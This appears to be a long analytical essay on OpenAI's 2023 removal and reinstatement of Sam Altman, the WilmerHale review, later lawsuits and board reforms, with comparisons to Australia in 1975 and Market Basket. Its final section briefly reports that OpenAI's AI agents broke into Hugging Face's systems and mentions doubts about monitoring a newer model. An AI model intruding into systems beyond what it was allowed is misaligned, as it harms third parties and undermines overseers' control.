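Employees had asked in their letter for more than the settlement gave them. Taylor, one of the two new directors they had suggested, joined the board, but Will Hurd, the other, did not return, and D'Angelo stayed. The New Yorker later reported that Altman, too, had insisted several times that everyone who had supported his removal should leave the board.

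The investigation was the departing directors' most valuable gain. Ronan Farrow, who wrote The New Yorker's April 2026 article with Andrew Marantz, told The Verge in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the directors had made it a condition of leaving. They had failed to persuade the staff that Altman was unreliable, but lawyers with access to the documents might still establish whether he was.

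Toner had told executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, but the board restored Altman rather than let the company dissolve. Marcus took this as proof that the board genuinely preferred to keep the company. The inference is reasonable, since no court or shareholder could have forced the directors to agree to the settlement. The settlement is weaker evidence of Toner's own preference, because a board of four needed only three votes.

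### Who chose the new directors

The outgoing directors formally chose their successors, because nobody else could elect a director of the charity. In practice, a candidate also had to satisfy Altman, the executives, the investors and Microsoft, which had vetoed at least two candidates. Taylor had been named on the investors' list and in the employee letter.

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers in *Musk v. Altman*, said that Nadella had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He may not have needed to demand it, because he had already offered jobs to the whole staff. The vetoes are better evidence of his role in choosing directors than either man's description.

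Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the removal, and there is no evidence that either had promised Altman anything. But they owed their seats to an agreement whose main term was his return. If they had later found against him, they would have had to undo that agreement, and the employees who had threatened to leave in November could have repeated the threat. D'Angelo had the opposite conflict of interest, because he had voted for the removal.

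The three men were meant to be a temporary board. Taylor wrote that the aim was to build "a qualified and diverse board" and improve OpenAI's governance procedures, as Fortune (2023) reported. The settlement removed both women from the board, which drew criticism.

In *We need to democratize AI*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas argued that accountability is key to legitimacy. They found it alarming that OpenAI, its staff and everyone else were at the mercy of four directors who had explained themselves only vaguely. They were criticising the old board, but no outside body had a formal say in choosing the new one either. They wanted a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. Giving employees more votes would not achieve that, because OpenAI's employees had a great deal of money at stake.

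### The WilmerHale review

A Special Committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Over the next three months its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, OpenAI executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. They considered the management and governance complaints that the old board had heard, and some issues they identified themselves. Taylor and Summers later wrote that Toner and McCauley had given ample input.

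This was a much fuller inquiry than the old directors had made. OpenAI published the result on 8 March 2024, in a summary of about 400 words. Some of the findings favoured the old board:

- The directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss Altman.
- Their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- They had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems inside the company.

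Others went against it:

- The directors had acted on a shortened timetable and given key stakeholders no advance notice.
- They had not made a full inquiry.
- They had not given Altman an opportunity to address their concerns.
- They had not anticipated that their actions would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the authority to act, but faulted them for not fully investigating their concerns, hearing Altman's response or consulting others first. It found that they removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not over product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

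The remaining finding, and the one most people remember, is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than it sounds. Conduct mandates removal when directors would be failing in their duty if they kept the chief executive, as they might after discovering a fraud. Much less serious conduct can justify removal, and WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the discretion to remove him. The published summary does not establish whether they had a good reason to do so.

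Journalists read more into the finding that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman. Peers, in The Information's *Altman Is More Powerful Than Ever; Trump's TikTok Reversal*, described the outcome as Altman's "complete exoneration". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him. Neither conclusion follows from it. Gerut also thought the summary's largest gap was that it does not explain what caused the loss of trust.

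The directors' main complaints were about facts. With access to so many documents and witnesses, WilmerHale could presumably tell whether Altman had misreported the safety approvals or McCauley's opinion of Toner. In its summary, OpenAI described the old board as sincere and hasty, but it published nothing on either question, so employees could not learn from the summary whether the board had been right.

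The same day, the new board announced that it endorsed the rehiring of Altman and Brockman and had full confidence in both. It also announced Altman's return to the board, less than four months after the settlement had kept him off it. Gerut reported that Brockman was rejoining the board too, but OpenAI announced a seat only for Altman.

Three other directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. They had experience running large organisations, which the old board had mostly lacked.

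The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on OpenAI's mission. These were sensible responses to problems the old directors had raised. The hotline might help a junior employee who feared retaliation, but it would have done less for someone like Murati, because Altman would probably have known that complaints about their private meetings came from her.

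### A review without a written report

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never released a written report of the investigation. Farrow told The Verge that the findings had never been put in writing. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed.

The magazine also reported conflicting accounts of who had heard the findings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the reporters that continuing doubts about the review could make another one necessary.

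According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee several times, and the full board then followed the committee's recommendation. The full board was then Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee's two chairs were a majority of the body they were advising. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined after the review was over. The announcement does not resolve the dispute, but if nobody briefed them, three of the seven directors began supervising Altman without knowing what the investigators had learned about him.

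People also disagree about how much the lawyers investigated. OpenAI described a wide-ranging review, but thezvi reads The New Yorker's account as showing that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the broad investigation they had promised and look only for specific crimes, and calls the result "mostly fake".

Calling the review "mostly fake" is too harsh, since a sham review would probably not have found that the old board's accusation accurately stated its reasons. But a genuine review can still be narrow. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is what one would expect if the committee mainly wanted to know whether he had done something so serious that he could not stay.

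The New Yorker's account relies partly on unnamed people, some of whom may hold grudges. But Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and rejected damaging allegations about Altman's private life that his rivals were circulating. Even thezvi, who is no admirer of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair, though it tended to make things look suspicious.

OpenAI may have had respectable reasons to avoid a written report. Witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published, and a company that publishes its lawyers' findings can lose the right to keep related advice confidential. Opponents in a lawsuit may also demand the documents, and a magistrate judge did order OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

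These reasons don't explain why the public summary had to be so short. OpenAI could have withheld names and legal advice and still said which of the directors' complaints the evidence supported. It could also have given every new director a confidential written account, though a court might have had to decide whether Musk could see it.

The removal therefore only partly meets the review test. Outside lawyers saw the evidence, and the committee that hired them could formally have recommended that Altman leave. But the public learned almost nothing about whether the complaints were accurate. The result was also hard to change by then, because Altman was already running the company again and had the support of nearly all the staff. The old directors deserve some credit for insisting on an investigation as they left, but they could have promised one on the day they dismissed him.

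### Toner and McCauley against the new board

Toner and McCauley set out their disagreement with their successors in The Economist in May 2024. They accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight, creating "a toxic culture of lying" and behaving in a psychologically abusive way. According to The Decoder, their main criticism was that he had the wrong personality to lead a company with OpenAI's potential influence.

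They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself but no longer did, and they called on governments to regulate companies effectively. Business Insider quotes their view that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance".

Taylor and Summers replied four days later that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They also disputed the description of his behaviour, and the Star quotes them as having found him "consistently collegial with his management team".

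The review that Taylor and Summers cited does not answer Toner and McCauley's accusation that Altman lied and resisted oversight. WilmerHale's finding about product safety has little bearing on whether he did. Its finding of a breakdown in trust does not settle the question either, since trust can break down because a chief executive lies or because directors wrongly come to believe that he does. Marcus was not sure that the reply was in good faith, but that suspicion goes further than the evidence, since Taylor and Summers had worked with Altman for six months and may simply have trusted what they saw.

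Toner and McCauley had weaknesses as witnesses too, because they had lost their seats in the dispute they were describing and their claims about how Altman treated executives were second-hand. One failed removal is also weak evidence that companies can't govern themselves, particularly when the directors made avoidable mistakes in carrying it out. But WilmerHale had been in a position to check Toner and McCauley's specific claims. Taylor and Summers controlled what OpenAI disclosed about the review, so they could have replied with findings on those claims instead of their own impressions of Altman.

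### What the courts and Congress added

Musk's lawsuit revealed much of what OpenAI had kept private. Musk wanted the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, unwind the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board.

A nine-person jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026 it found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims that day (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not reach the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026).

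As a result, no court ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and nobody asked this court whether the removal was proper. The removal came up because Musk said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the directors had noticed in 2023. The verdict neither supports nor undermines the directors' judgment of Altman.

The trial's main contribution was evidence, including sworn accounts and text messages from the five days. Such messages are often better evidence than memories two years later. Fortune (2026) reported that one exchange became a popular joke online. Altman had asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

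Altman also answered the complaints in public under cross-examination. Wang reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings", said "I was not trying to deceive the board", and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". This was closer to a hearing than anything the directors had given him. But it came two and a half years after the removal, Musk's lawyer chose the questions to help Musk's case, and the jury did not have to decide whether Altman's answers were true.

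Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced in May 2026 that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his argument that it would set a precedent "to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. A successful appeal would probably lead to further proceedings on the charity claims, but it offers no obvious route to a ruling on the removal.

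On 8 May 2026, while the trial was under way, House Oversight Committee chair James Comer (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's new board had reportedly created to review such conflicts, including Altman's, and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He set a deadline of 22 May.

Comer relied heavily on reporting in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, the fusion company into which he had put $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about it because they worried that their messages would end up in court.

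The letter contains allegations and questions, not findings. It also overstates how much Altman's investments had to do with his dismissal. Those investments are not among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed under oath, though Toner has cited Altman's ownership of the startup fund. Still, Comer reasonably asked whether the stronger conflict-of-interest policy announced in March 2024 worked in practice. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its audit committee for outsiders to judge.

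### The reversal under the same six tests

The board's authority to reverse the removal was clearer than its authority for the removal itself. The directors could appoint a chief executive and elect new board members, and Altman and Brockman, the two people best placed to challenge the paperwork, had accepted the deal. The pressure on the directors was lawful and did not invalidate their agreement. Settling was also a defensible way to protect the charity's assets when the company was about to lose nearly all its staff.

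The four directors had accused Altman of misleading them, and they brought him back before anyone independent had checked whether he had. The people pressing for his return had a stake in the result, and most had not seen the evidence. There was no time for a full investigation that week, so bringing him back without a board seat while lawyers investigated was a sensible compromise. But the arrangement was provisional in name only, because the board would have had to dismiss him again to remove him. If it had put him on leave instead, he would have returned only if it decided to bring him back.

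The directors got a better hearing than Altman had. Employees accused them in writing of being unfit to oversee OpenAI, and the directors took part in the settlement talks. They also heard from Altman before they reinstated him. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, they pressed him on a tense call after the dismissal to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied that he couldn't change his personality. Altman told the magazine he did not recall saying this. If he did say it, the directors settled without the admission they had wanted.

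**Consultation.** The reversal did best on this test. Everyone whose cooperation OpenAI needed had a say, and several had something close to a veto. But the test covers only those whose cooperation was needed, which excludes the charity's beneficiaries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not take part in the negotiations, so only the directors whom everyone else was trying to replace could speak for the public.

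Altman had the advantage in November because he was willing to explain himself to investors. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow described him telling them, in effect, that the board had fired him over something vaporous. Farrow also said the old board had not been very transparent. The old board had accused Altman without giving examples, and the new board repeated the mistake by declaring its confidence in him without saying what it had concluded about the accusations. Most employees probably minded less the second time because they had got the result they wanted, which is consistent with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's research.

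WilmerHale was hired to examine Altman's removal, and nobody with the power to correct the reversal has examined that in the same way. Britain's competition authority looked into Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but not into whether the directors had settled on fair terms. The obvious body to order a review was the new board, whose first members owed their seats to the settlement. They endorsed Altman's rehiring based on an investigation into his dismissal, but even a finding against the old board would not have shown that its opponents had acted well.

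## Lessons for safety advocates who hold a power they have never used

The OpenAI directors' right to dismiss the chief executive was a reserve power, a formal power kept for emergencies and seldom or never used. Such a power can work unused, because a chief executive who knows the board can dismiss him has a reason to keep it informed. Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. But while a power goes unused, an observer can't tell from the outside whether people respect it or have forgotten it. Nobody at OpenAI could tell which was true of the board's power until the directors tried to use it.

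### Why an unused power is fragile

People who have never used a power have had no practice with it. The legal part of a dismissal is short, and lawyers can draft it. The harder work comes in the hours afterwards, when someone has to brief executives, answer questions from staff and reassure suppliers. OpenAI's directors were doing all of this together for the first time.

People also do not expect a power to be used when it never has been. OpenAI's investors and employees had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, but few people plan around a clause that has never been used. When the directors acted on it, many staff saw this as an attack on the company rather than a safeguard working as intended.

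Third, the holders can't gauge how people will react if they use the power. They have no earlier case to learn from, and asking people how they would respond may give the plan away. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, misjudged how employees would respond.

These weaknesses make each other worse, because a power over an organisation works only if people obey it, and most people obey when they expect others to. People obey court orders partly because they have seen others comply with thousands of earlier ones. A power that has never been used has no such history, so when it is first used everyone has to guess what others will do, and people move to the side that looks more likely to win.

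Two cases from outside AI help separate the general problem from the specific mistakes OpenAI's directors made. The parallels are an interpretation, and neither case closely matches OpenAI's.

### Australia, 1975

Australia's governor-general represents the monarch and normally acts on the prime minister's advice. In October 1975 the opposition used its numbers in the Senate to hold up the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government, putting public services at risk. Whitlam refused to call the general election the opposition wanted. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him.

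Kerr gave Whitlam no warning, for much the same reason that OpenAI's directors gave Altman none. The Queen could remove a governor-general on the prime minister's advice, and Kerr later told the Palace that a warning might have led Whitlam to seek Kerr's dismissal while Kerr was considering his (*Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*, 1975). He did not warn the Palace either. On the day of the dismissal, he wrote to the Queen's private secretary that the responsibility was his own and that it was better for the Queen not to know in advance (*Letter from Sir John Kerr*, 1975).

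Kerr prepared much better than the OpenAI directors did. According to his published reasons, reproduced by PM Transcripts, he consulted the Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, once he had made up his mind. In his memoir, *November the Eleventh* (Kerr, 1978), he recalled drafting those reasons the day before so that they would be ready. He attached them to the letter he handed to Whitlam, in which he said he would publish them immediately and ask the leader of the opposition to form a caretaker government until an election (Kerr, 1975).

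That leader, Malcolm Fraser, accepted at once. The Senate passed the budget the same afternoon, and Fraser won the election in December by a large margin.

Kerr's decision held even though he gave Whitlam no real hearing, so surprise alone does not make a dismissal fail. Kerr had a successor who was certain to accept and who already led about half the country's politicians. His reasons concerned a budget deadlock that everyone could see, so he had little to prove and no informant to protect. Voters would also judge the result within weeks, so people who were furious with Kerr could try to return Whitlam to office at the election instead of refusing to obey the new government.

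Kerr also had advantages that no board has. Civil servants and courts were used to following constitutional forms, and Australians could not move to another country over a weekend and keep their jobs.

The dismissal also hurt Kerr's reputation. The Australian Constitution Centre's *The 1975 Constitutional Crisis* (2023) notes that people still argue over whether he had the authority to dismiss Whitlam in those circumstances, and that some think he acted too quickly. If he had warned Whitlam and kept his own office, fewer people might have regarded the dismissal as an ambush. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since.

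### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain with about 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees. Its case is unusually useful because its boards dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, twice. A revolt by staff and customers brought him back after the first dismissal, but he has not been reinstated since the second.

Demoulas ran the company well and saw little need for a board. In 2012 he told directors that "there's only one boss in the company". In June 2014 a relative switched sides in a family feud, which gave the branch of Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares and then of the board. The new majority fired him for failing to give the board information or to meet its members when they asked. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out this history in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), after a trial over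 Demoulas's second dismissal.

Those grounds resembled the OpenAI directors' complaints, and the reaction was also similar. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. The walkout lasted six weeks, and the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire joined the negotiations (Boston 25 News, 2026). Demoulas and his three sisters ended the dispute by agreeing to buy out the cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

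Demoulas claimed he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster did not believe him, and found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

By 2019 the sisters were unhappy too. Together they held about 60% of the shares, and over several years they replaced their brother's allies with three independent directors. The three had a majority of the five-member board by late 2023, but did not dismiss him for almost two more years. They took these steps first:

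1. In August 2024 they gave him a written list of five requests. He was to provide budgets, seek approval for projects above $10 million, bring senior managers to board meetings, stop the company celebrating the 2014 walkout, and help to find a successor from outside his own children.
2. In January 2025, after he had made little progress, one of them asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve. Two of them asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out again.
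3. In April they heard from two people that his lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides. He also paid staff a $15 million bonus in recognition of 2014 without telling the board.
4. In May they hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that left out the one director they expected to warn him. The committee suspended Demoulas and his closest allies with pay while a law firm investigated.
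5. In September the law firm reported, mediation failed, and the board dismissed him. The directors went to court the same day to have the dismissal confirmed.

Demoulas fought back. His spokesperson ran a website that published the directors' personal contact details, and some directors received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally staff, but this time the company kept operating. In April 2026 Laster ruled for the directors and noted that the business had performed well since Demoulas left.

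Demoulas has said he will not appeal, though his spokesperson still calls the removal a coup. Chuck Casassa, who started as a bagger in 1976, became president in late April (Grocery Dive, 2026). The interim chief executive, who had been chief financial officer for more than 25 years, was retiring. The board had not named a permanent successor at that point, according to the Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026).

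An outside law firm ran the investigation, but the firm was not fully independent. Quinn Emanuel was advising the three directors and helping to draft the suspension letters before it began investigating, and it later represented them at trial. In his *Market Basket Answer and Counterclaim* (2025), Demoulas called the investigation a pretext and accused the directors of falsifying board minutes. Laster found one director's edit to the minutes "questionable" but did not find bad faith. The investigators did interview Demoulas and 24 current and former employees, and he and his lawyers never disputed the conclusions of their 36-page report. Demoulas had a much fuller inquiry and hearing than Altman did, but a board that wants skeptics to trust the findings should hire a firm that does not already advise its directors.

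The two dismissals involved the same company and the same man, but they don't isolate the effect of procedure, because other things changed between them. The sisters' votes can't be the whole explanation for the second result, since the cousins had a majority of the shares in 2014 and lost anyway. But unlike the cousins, the sisters did not agree to sell. The power had also been tested by 2025, and the directors knew what a revolt would look like because they had seen one.

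### Acting sooner and in smaller steps

Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's note on the Market Basket ruling, recommends that boards present specific concerns in writing, let management respond and bring in outside advisers before acting. For OpenAI's board, that would have meant making formal demands in late 2022 or early 2023, for instance that Altman report every safety approval in writing, rather than collecting grievances until dismissal was the only step left.

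A board can also use small steps to learn how likely the company is to accept its decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board thinks its company is equally likely to be one where dismissing the chief executive would hold 90% of the time or one where it would hold 10% of the time, so the overall chance is 50%. The board first uses a smaller power, such as appointing a director whom the chief executive opposes. The first kind of company would accept this 80% of the time, and the second kind 30%. If the company accepts the appointment, the chance that a dismissal would hold rises to about 68%, and if it refuses, the chance falls to about 28%.

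If the company accepts the appointment, the probability that it is the obedient kind is about 73% (odds of 80 to 30), and a dismissal would hold about 68% of the time. If it resists, that probability falls to about 22% (odds of 20 to 70), and a dismissal would hold about 28% of the time. The board could then go ahead with the dismissal in the first case and look for another remedy in the second. OpenAI's directors had little evidence of this kind, because although Altman had accepted objections from them, they had hardly ever forced a decision on him that he was determined to resist.

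The drawback is that each step warns the chief executive. Market Basket's directors could safely warn Demoulas because their seats depended on his sisters and he could not remove them. At OpenAI, Altman had a vote on who sat on the board, had tried to push out two of the three independent directors, and would have regained the upper hand if one supporter of his removal had changed sides. Toner and her colleagues had held a majority only since the summer of 2023.

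The advice is sound for a board with secure members but otherwise dangerous. For a board in the position OpenAI's was in, the smaller step worth taking first is to protect its majority by filling empty seats and fixing terms that a chief executive can't cut short. It should do this when relations are good, since a chief executive who trusts the board has less reason to object.

### Preparing the successor, the reasons and the allies

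Other critics accept that the directors may have had to act suddenly but fault them for having nothing ready. They include lawyers at Foley & Lardner, the investor Laurie Yoler and, in hindsight, Sutskever himself.

Both comparisons support this view. Kerr had a willing successor and a finished statement. Market Basket's directors had an experienced finance chief who could take over, and they had spent months thinking about a walkout before the suspension. Unlike these two decisions, OpenAI's depended on someone, Murati, who had not promised to defend it.

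Preparation of this kind looks like plotting, and judges have disagreed about how far directors may go. In its 2016 *OptimisCorp* order, the Delaware Supreme Court was reluctant to encourage board factions to develop "Pearl Harbor-like plans" against management. Laster thought that language excessive. He also wrote that *Adlerstein*, the 2002 decision that protected a founder with enough votes to block his own removal, was wrong to entitle such a director to extra warning.

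ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that Laster considers it wrong for a board to deceive a director about a meeting, but not to surprise them. This makes Altman's legal complaint about surprise weaker than it was in 2023. Boards still can't surprise directors whenever they like, because Laster was dealing with regular meetings, Delaware law still requires fair notice for special ones, and a trial judge like Laster can't overrule the Delaware Supreme Court.

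Safety advocates are probably most likely to go wrong in choosing allies, because it is natural to confide in people who share one's fears about AI. The people OpenAI's directors considered for the board's empty seats were mostly safety researchers, but people who already agreed with the directors could not have kept the company running. The directors needed a research leader whom the staff would follow, someone with direct access to Microsoft, and an investor willing to say that the sale of employees' shares could go ahead. These allies did not have to share the directors' views on AI, only to think that a chief executive should not mislead a board.

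A board can do some of the preparation for a dismissal before it has any complaint against the chief executive. Just as organisations practise for fires and cyberattacks, directors could run a yearly exercise in which the chief executive has suddenly gone, and decide who takes over, who calls the main supplier and what to tell staff in the first hour. The chief executive can take part, since illness would raise the same questions. An exercise would not show how staff would feel about a dismissal, but with one, OpenAI's directors would have found out much earlier that they had no one to put in front of the company.

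### Acting only on what can be explained

Shear and Murati complained about the directors' silence, and Landemore and Tasioulas argue that legitimacy depends on accountability. Both points suggest a stricter lesson, that directors should not act if they can't explain their reasons to the people affected.

Requiring a board to act only on charges it can defend in public has clear advantages. It forces directors to write the announcement before the vote, which shows them how strong their evidence is. OpenAI's directors could have met this standard, since they had seen most of the incidents themselves. The rule would also make a board rely less on untested accusations like those in the Sutskever memo.

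But the rule would protect the wrong people if boards applied it strictly. An executive whose staff are too frightened to be named would be safer than one whose staff speak openly, and a board that learned of a security failure might be unable to describe it without making it worse. Kerr never faced this difficulty because his evidence was public, but AI safety boards often will, since the relevant facts may concern unreleased models.

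A board that lacks firm evidence can reasonably take temporary action. Michigan Public's *Market Basket CEO is put on leave in new spat* (2025) reported that the board cited allegations of a planned work stoppage when it announced the suspension. The directors had two second-hand reports and had not verified either. That would have been thin support for a dismissal, but they could reverse a suspension, and they paired it with an investigation. ArentFox Schiff notes that the judge treated the decision to suspend first and investigate later as a protected business judgment. Directors can act on less evidence when they can undo the decision and have named people to investigate, but they should require more before a dismissal that would be hard to reverse.

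### Whether any procedure would have been enough

Toner and McCauley drew the most pessimistic lesson, that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and governments must regulate. If they are right, advice on preparing a successor is irrelevant. The directors had no money, computers or staff of their own, while their opponents had all three and stood to lose the sale of employees' shares.

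The 2014 walkout complicates this explanation. Thousands of Market Basket workers gave up wages to bring back a chief executive, though they were not about to sell shares worth millions. They did have a stake in how he ran the company, which shared profits with staff, but loyalty can bring down a board without a tender offer. The 2025 case suggests that a prepared board can withstand employees' loyalty to a chief executive. It doesn't establish that a board can withstand that loyalty combined with a great deal of money, and the Market Basket directors, unlike OpenAI's, had owners behind them who would bear the losses of a long fight.

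Store workers are also easier to replace than AI researchers, and no rival offered to hire all of Market Basket's employees at once. Because Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's employees, the directors might have lost most of the research staff even if they had done everything on the list.

The blogger Zvi takes nearly the opposite view, that the directors lost because Altman was willing to wreck the company. If so, a different chief executive might have accepted dismissal. The choice of chief executive is then a safeguard, but an unreliable one, because a board may not find out how he would react until it dismisses him.

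Regulation would deal with part of the problem. A regulator's authority does not end when employees resign, and a legal duty to report safety reviews accurately would bind Altman wherever he worked. OpenAI's directors could give instructions only inside the company. Public officials would also have voters' backing, as Kerr did within weeks of his decision, while the directors could point only to their reading of a charter.

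A regulator with the power to halt an AI company could hesitate to use it for the same reasons a board might. Its officials would have no practice using the power, and they would face a popular product and well-funded opponents. They would also depend on people inside the company to tell them the truth. Regulation and a competent board are therefore poor substitutes for each other. One failed removal is too little evidence to show that boards can't work, just as the earlier failed removal at Market Basket would have been in 2014.

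### Who could remove Altman now

OpenAI has rebuilt the board oversight that failed in 2023. In March 2024 the new board made changes meant to bring problems to directors earlier, including a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee until September, when it became a committee of outside directors led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

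The restructuring of October 2025 changed who votes on the chief executive. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. According to Schizer's analysis, dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees.

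Under the new rule, dismissing Altman takes the votes of two-thirds of the outside directors, and insiders' votes don't count. With seven outside directors, that means five votes, so any three could keep him in office. In November 2023, OpenAI had three directors who did not work for the company, and two-thirds of three is two. If the rule works as described and had applied then, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. They would have avoided the long wait for his vote and his change of mind three days later, but they would still have faced opposition from the staff and Microsoft.

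The Foundation can also replace the directors of the business, and the new directors could then dismiss Altman. The four directors used a similar two-step process in 2023, when they first removed two colleagues. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so a Foundation director who wanted Altman gone would be asking colleagues to replace themselves for having kept him.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, tried to reduce this overlap before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Their conditions included these:

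- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the directors of the business, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings the chair can observe.
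- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must not sit on the board of the business.

These conditions fix several things that went wrong in 2023. Directors can now act on safety by stopping a release, which is a smaller step than dismissing someone and easier to explain. A chief executive would also find it harder to keep the committee's chair uninformed. Two state officials now have reason to watch OpenAI and legal grounds to go to court if it breaks its commitments, though neither can simply dismiss a chief executive.

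The conditions do not remove the pressures that reversed the removal. Employees can still leave, investors can still withhold money, and the charity now holds about a quarter of the ordinary shares in a company whose value depends on keeping both happy. Two directors who serve only the Foundation can raise difficult questions but can't outvote the others. If the committee ever orders a halt against management's wishes, its members will have no practice using that power, and the people affected may not expect it. The committee would be wise to use the power early on something modest, such as delaying a minor release by a week, so that staff come to see its orders as normal.

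### The dismissals of October 2026

Altman's management also made a contested dismissal at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

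That July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model. They also denied foul play in their dealings with METR and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety warnings and cited an internal investigation, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026).

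There is little doubt that OpenAI has the authority to dismiss employees, except where whistleblower laws protect them. The other tests are harder to apply, because a company owes the public much less explanation when it dismisses a researcher than a board does when it dismisses a famous chief executive. Employers also have good reason to keep personnel files private. But the employees should learn the specific complaint and have a chance to answer it, and their colleagues need to know what conduct to avoid.

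By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI did a poor job of hearing them out before dismissing them. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Company records should be able to settle such a claim quickly, and a short hearing before the dismissal would have let her raise it.

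OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but it did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The old board had also relied on a pattern and withheld the particulars. Both patterns may be real, but outsiders can't judge them without examples.

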